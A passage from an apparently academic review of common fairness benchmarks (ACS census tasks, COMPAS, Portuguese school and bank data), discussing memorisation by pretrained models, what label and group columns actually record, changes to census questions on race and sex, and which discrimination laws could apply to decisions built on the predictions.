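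Bordt and colleagues also separated memory from general knowledge. With 20 labelled examples, GPT-4 reached 78% accuracy on the 2022 ACSIncome data. Accuracy fell to 57% when they replaced the column names with X1, X2 and so on and rescaled the values. Most of the model's ability therefore came from knowing what the columns mean, for example that surgeons earn more than cashiers. Such knowledge is legitimate, but it can include stereotypes, and it comes from text that nobody selected to represent the US population.

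Models pretrained only on synthetic tables, such as TabPFNv2, TabICL and FairTFM, cannot have memorised census rows. But TabDPT learned from real tables, and Real-TabPFN adds training on real data to a TabPFN model, so a researcher has to check which tables the version in use was trained on.

A model pretrained on synthetic data can still become fitted to public benchmarks it never trained on, because developers compare many versions and keep the one that does best on those benchmarks. FairTFM's published figures show intermediate versions that appear to do better than the final one on the 120 test tasks. Kenfack and colleagues acknowledge that choosing among them would require separate validation data, and they use the final versions in their tables of averages.

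Unlike fixed files such as Bank Marketing, the ACS publishes new records every year, so a model can be tested on records released after its pretraining ended. The model could not have memorised these records, and its developers could not have used them to choose between versions.

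## What a gap between groups in these datasets can show

Researchers test fairness methods with decisions in mind, such as who gets a loan, a job or a place on a course. None of the four datasets records such a decision. A smaller gap on ACSIncome is a result about a model's predictions for survey respondents, and drawing conclusions about lenders or employers from it requires further argument.

### The case against COMPAS as a benchmark

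The most thorough objection to skipping that argument concerns COMPAS, the data on American defendants. Bao, Zhou and colleagues, in *It's COMPASlicated* (2021), advise researchers to stop using criminal justice data as generic test material. Fairness methods assume that the label, the group and the features record what their names suggest, and in this data all of them are doubtful:

- **Label.** A defendant counts as reoffending if the police arrest them again, which depends partly on where the police patrol. Tools that claim to predict flight mostly predict missed court dates, and people often miss court because of work or transport.
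- **Group.** One study found that officers recorded race inconsistently for everyone except people they had recorded as Black.
- **Features.** A former public defender in New Orleans explained that three past arrests meant little for a Black man, because police there arrested Black men constantly for trivial things. For a white man, they were a bad sign.
- **Rows.** Only people whom a judge releases can be arrested again, so nobody knows what the detained would have done. This is the problem of selective labels.

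Even with better data, a risk score with equal error rates across groups can still lead to unequal detention, because judges can ignore the score and each jurisdiction chooses its own cut-offs. Across different tools, "high risk" has meant a predicted chance of re-arrest ranging from 10% to 42%.

Researchers who take the data out of this setting can get even its basic meaning wrong. One of Bao's co-authors has on several occasions reviewed papers that treated a "high risk" prediction as the desirable outcome for a defendant because the file codes it as positive. Bao and colleagues partly blame how computer science conferences work. Authors sometimes add a dataset in less than a week to satisfy reviewers, and their papers may be rejected if they leave out a popular one.

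Legast and colleagues also follow earlier practice when they label girls as the protected group and boys as the privileged one in the Portuguese-language file of the Portuguese school data, where girls pass more often than boys. Nothing about the two schools supports this choice.

Bao and colleagues limit their advice to criminal justice and leave open whether good benchmarks can exist for systems used in that field. Census, school and bank records avoid some of the problems because their labels, such as income, don't come from policing. But these datasets also leave out the step from a prediction to a decision.

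### Facts as labels

| Task | What a "yes" records | Who determines it | Who is missing from the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Income above $50,000 | Many employers, and workers' own choices | People who did not work in the past year |
| ACSEmployment | Being at work last week | Workers, their families and employers | People sleeping rough |
| Student Performance | A passing final grade | The pupil and the school's teachers | Teenagers who had already left school |
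| Bank Marketing | Agreeing to a deposit | The client | Anyone who was not a client |

In ACSIncome, ACSEmployment and Bank Marketing, no single institution produces the label, so there is nobody to hold accountable for a gap in it. Discrimination can still affect the labels, but the fairness measures do not separate it from other causes. Suppose a firm employs 100 men and 100 women who do the same work equally well, and pays 60 of the men and 40 of the women more than $50,000. A model that predicts every income correctly has no gap in error rates, although the firm underpays women. Its demographic parity difference is 20 points, but it would be the same if the firm paid everyone fairly and more of the women had chosen part-time hours.

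The grade in Student Performance is a partial exception, because teachers award it and a school can change how they mark. If teachers marked boys down, a model that predicted grades accurately would repeat that unfair decision. But a grade also measures what a pupil knows, and the files contain no second measurement, such as an anonymous exam, that would separate unfair marking from differences in knowledge.

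The last column of the table resembles the problem of selective labels. Many young people in Portugal left school early at the time, so the Student Performance data, which was meant to help prevent school failure, largely leaves out the pupils whom schools had served worst. ACSIncome likewise leaves out women who could not find work because of their sex, so a gap between men and women in that dataset does not reflect their lost income.

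Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, describe the general difficulty as a difference between what researchers want to measure and what they observe. They also call the income task in UCI Adult contrived, because predicting income from social and economic facts has little obvious use. This criticism applies equally to ACSIncome, which has nearly the same label.

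### Comparing methods without studying inequality

Ding and colleagues cite Bao and colleagues with approval and respond to their criticism as it applies to their own datasets. Social scientists use census data to study inequality in income, jobs and housing, but Ding and colleagues say their contribution is different. They offer the tasks for comparing methods, studying how fairness criteria relate to each other, and checking whether a method still works in another state. None of these uses requires anyone to make a decision from an ACSIncome prediction.

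Papers can soundly compare methods on these datasets as long as they keep the comparison separate from claims about discrimination. Suppose method A cuts the equal opportunity difference between men and women on ACSIncome from 10 points to 3, and method B cuts it to 6. To show that A leaves a smaller gap, a paper only has to test both methods on the same rows, with the same measure and enough people. To show that A "reduces discrimination", it would also have to show that somebody uses the predictions, that women whom the model wrongly classifies as low earners lose something as a result, and that the recorded incomes are worth reproducing. ACSIncome has no evidence on any of these points.

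Some papers claim more than a gap between groups can show. *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023) warns that a disparity between two groups in COMPAS need not mean systematic discrimination, but a few sentences later calls a better score on one metric "a vast improvement in fairness". O'Neill and Costello go further by claiming that Bank Marketing contains documented disparate treatment, which is a claim about the bank's conduct. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) is more careful. It reports results on COMPAS because the method it extends was tested on that dataset, and presents them "only as a technical comparison".

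Ding and colleagues found that the gap in true positive rates between White and Black people was no smaller in 2018 than in 1994, and they gave "persistent social inequality" as a fundamental reason. This is a claim about American society, and a comparison of two different surveys is weak evidence for it.

Even a ranking of methods can change if label errors differ between groups, as Defrance and colleagues found with the biased school labels. Fabris and colleagues note that people tend to under-report their income in household surveys. If one group does so more than another, the error can also affect how methods rank on income data.

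A gap can also come more from one trained model than from the data. On COMPAS, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) found that individual models had very different error rates by group. After averaging many models, the gap in false positive rates was only about 2 to 3 percentage points, far below what many papers report. The effect is probably weaker on the national census tables, which are much larger than COMPAS, but it could be just as strong on the 649 Portuguese pupils.

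### What the sex and race questions leave out

The categories in the census tasks depend on the wording of the American Community Survey (ACS). The question on the 2022 form, which IPUMS hosts, is "What is Person 1's sex?", with instructions to mark one box, male or female. The Census Bureau's *Get Help Responding to the ACS* specifies biological sex. One member of a household usually answers for everyone, so many entries come from a relative.

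The ACS has no question on gender identity or sexual orientation, and plans to add them have failed. The Census Bureau's *ACS Research & Evaluation Analysis Plan* describes a 2024 test of both questions, funded by Congress. That November, Schneider (2024) reported in *Sexual orientation, gender ID on track to be on US Census Bureau* that officials expected to add them within three years. In January 2025 an executive order directed federal agencies to record sex only as male or female and to stop collecting gender identity. Medina (2026) reports in *LGBTQ Data at the Census Bureau* that the bureau then halted its research on gender identity questions for the ACS. Therefore, no version of ACSIncome or ACSEmployment can show how a model treats transgender people.

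The ACS form asks about Hispanic origin and race in separate questions, with a note that Hispanic origins are not races. Both tasks include the race column but not the Hispanic origin column. A researcher who uses the standard tasks therefore cannot measure a gap for Hispanic people, one of the largest minorities in the United States, without going back to the raw census file.

Some of that gap may appear under "some other race", a category that Hispanic respondents regularly choose, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026). Cruz and Hardt found a 16-point gap on ACSIncome between White and Black people, but a 38-point gap once they added Asian people and "some other race". The 38-point gap must involve at least one of the added groups. If it involves "some other race", many of the people in it are probably Hispanic, and the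 usual comparison of White and Black people leaves them out.

Middle Eastern and North African people are even harder to identify. The Census Bureau (2024) found that they tend to report their identity under the White category when they have no category of their own.

A new federal standard was meant to fix both problems. Its requirements include a single question on race and ethnicity and a Middle Eastern or North African category (Census Bureau, *Implementation of SPD 15 in the American Community Survey*, 2024). In December 2025 the bureau proposed the new question for the 2027 survey. Talking Points Memo reports that in May 2026 the bureau reversed this and kept the 1997 standards, after the White House budget office had twice postponed the deadline for agencies to comply with the new one.

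One advantage of the reversal for benchmark users is that race codes from 2027 will remain comparable with earlier ones. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights supports the new question and, in its *American Community Survey and Puerto Rico Community Survey Sign-On Letter* (2026), says it expects the question to raise the number of people who report more than one category. It asks the bureau to explain how to connect old and new data so that users do not mistake a change in the question for a change in the population. A fairness study that trained on data from before a change in the question and tested on later data would have the same problem.

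Two other proposals from 2026 may affect the race column:

- **Privacy rules.** The Commerce Department has banned the Census Bureau from adding noise to published data. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) warns that such methods are often the only way to release detailed records like the ACS microdata, from which the folktables package builds its tasks. If the bureau protects people by publishing less detail instead, small racial groups are likely to be among the first casualties.
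- **The ten-yearly census.** The Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) proposes restricting demographic questions such as race in the next population count. Wang (2026), in *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census*, reports that the count would no longer ask about race. The proposal concerns the forms for the count, and the ACS is a separate survey.

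The two Portuguese datasets, Student Performance and Bank Marketing, do not record ethnicity, so nobody can use them to check how a model treats Roma pupils, for example. Portugal's constitution restricts the computer processing of data on ethnic origin, which makes such columns rarer in Portuguese records than in American ones.

### Couples whom the marital status column misses

Who counts as married depends on who may legally marry. Same-sex couples could not marry in Texas until the Supreme Court's ruling of June 2015, which falls within the five years that folktables covers. Two women who had lived together in Dallas for twenty years might both be recorded as "never married" in the 2014 data and "married" in the 2018 data. Part of any change in the married group between those years therefore comes from the change in the law, not from a change in how people lived.

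The marital status column in the bank data has the same problem. The public files cover calls from May 2008 to November 2010, but Portugal did not allow same-sex marriage until June 2010. Before then, a client in a long same-sex relationship would have been recorded as "single" unless previously married. Since 2001, Portuguese law has also recognised couples who have lived together for more than two years, whatever their sex, but the column has no value for them.

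The relationship column in the census tasks misses some unmarried couples. For example, a woman who lives with her boyfriend in her parents' house is not coded as a partner if a parent is the reference person. Up to 2018, the column also does not separate same-sex from opposite-sex spouses. A researcher can find many married same-sex couples in the raw census file by matching people in the same household and comparing their sexes, but the finished task tables lack the household number needed to do this.

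### Where the law protects sex and marital status

Ding and colleagues note that their tasks include age, race and sex, which American law protects in various domains. Each law covers certain decisions by certain people, so whether one of these columns is protected depends on the domain.

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate against applicants because of sex or marital status in any part of a credit transaction. Its implementing rules classify people as married, unmarried or separated, and count single, divorced and widowed people as unmarried. A study that compares married people with everyone else therefore combines two of these statuses, unmarried and separated.

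Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans employment discrimination by sex but does not list marital status, although some states protect it. An employer that rejects married women but accepts married men discriminates by sex under Title VII. Testing sex and marital status separately can miss this pattern, which is a legal reason to test them together.

European discrimination law protects customers less broadly than workers. Directive 2004/113/EC requires equal treatment of men and women in access to goods and services, including banking, but does not apply to education or the content of advertising. The EU's general ban on age discrimination covers work but not banking. Portugal's constitution lists sex but not marital status among the grounds on which nobody may be disadvantaged, while its labour code lists both.

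| Task | A decision that would bring it under one of these laws | Does that law name sex? | Does it name marital status? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | A US lender uses predicted income to grant credit | Yes | Yes |
| ACSEmployment | A US employer uses the prediction to hire | Yes | Only in some states |
| Student Performance | A Portuguese state school uses predicted grades to award places | Yes, in the constitution | No |
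| Bank Marketing | A Portuguese bank refuses a deposit to some clients | Yes, in the EU directive | No |

None of the four tasks falls under these laws as it stands, because predicting a survey answer or a past purchase doesn't grant or refuse anyone anything. Bank Marketing differs most from the setting that papers often assume for it. A term deposit is not credit, so the American credit law would not apply even if the bank were American. The European directive that could apply protects men and women from unequal treatment, but the public files do not record the client's sex. It is also debatable whether choosing whom to telephone counts as access to a service or only as marketing.

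The law also limits lenders' use of threshold adjustment, the most successful method on these benchmarks. A US lender that set different cut-offs for married and unmarried applicants would be deciding by marital status, and would very probably break the credit law. The method's strong results on census data do not show that anyone could lawfully use it for the decisions that motivate the research.

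### Effects that a table of past records cannot contain

The four datasets record nothing that happens after the label, so they can't show how a decision would affect a person. In the earlier example of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, lowering the cut-off for women flagged 105 more of them, 35 of whom were truly positive. If being flagged means receiving a loan and being positive means being able to repay it, 70 of the 105 women receive a loan they can't repay. Defaulting may leave them worse off than a refusal would have. Equal opportunity depends only on the other 35, and the false positive rate includes the 70 but gives every error the same weight, regardless of the harm.

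The Student Performance files come closest to recording an intervention, since one column shows which pupils received extra support from the school. But schools presumably gave support to pupils who were already struggling, so it may have helped them even if their grades are lower than other pupils' grades. Measuring its effect would require comparing them with similar pupils who did not get it, ideally with support assigned at random.

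These datasets also cannot show how repeated decisions affect the same person. Bao and colleagues suggest that researchers may need data that follow people over time to study how disadvantages build up. The ACS draws a new sample of addresses each year, and its public files do not link a person's answers across years. The bank files do not link a client's rows either.

In Bank Marketing, the bank called everyone in its database and so learned every client's answer. If it had used Moro and colleagues' model to halve its calls, it would have missed about a fifth of the buyers, and the next model would have learned only from the clients the first one chose. If the first model had wrongly ranked widowed clients low, few of them would have been called, few would have appeared as buyers in the new data, and the second model would have had little chance to correct the mistake. A test on the public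 file cannot reveal this problem, because the file includes answers the bank would no longer collect.
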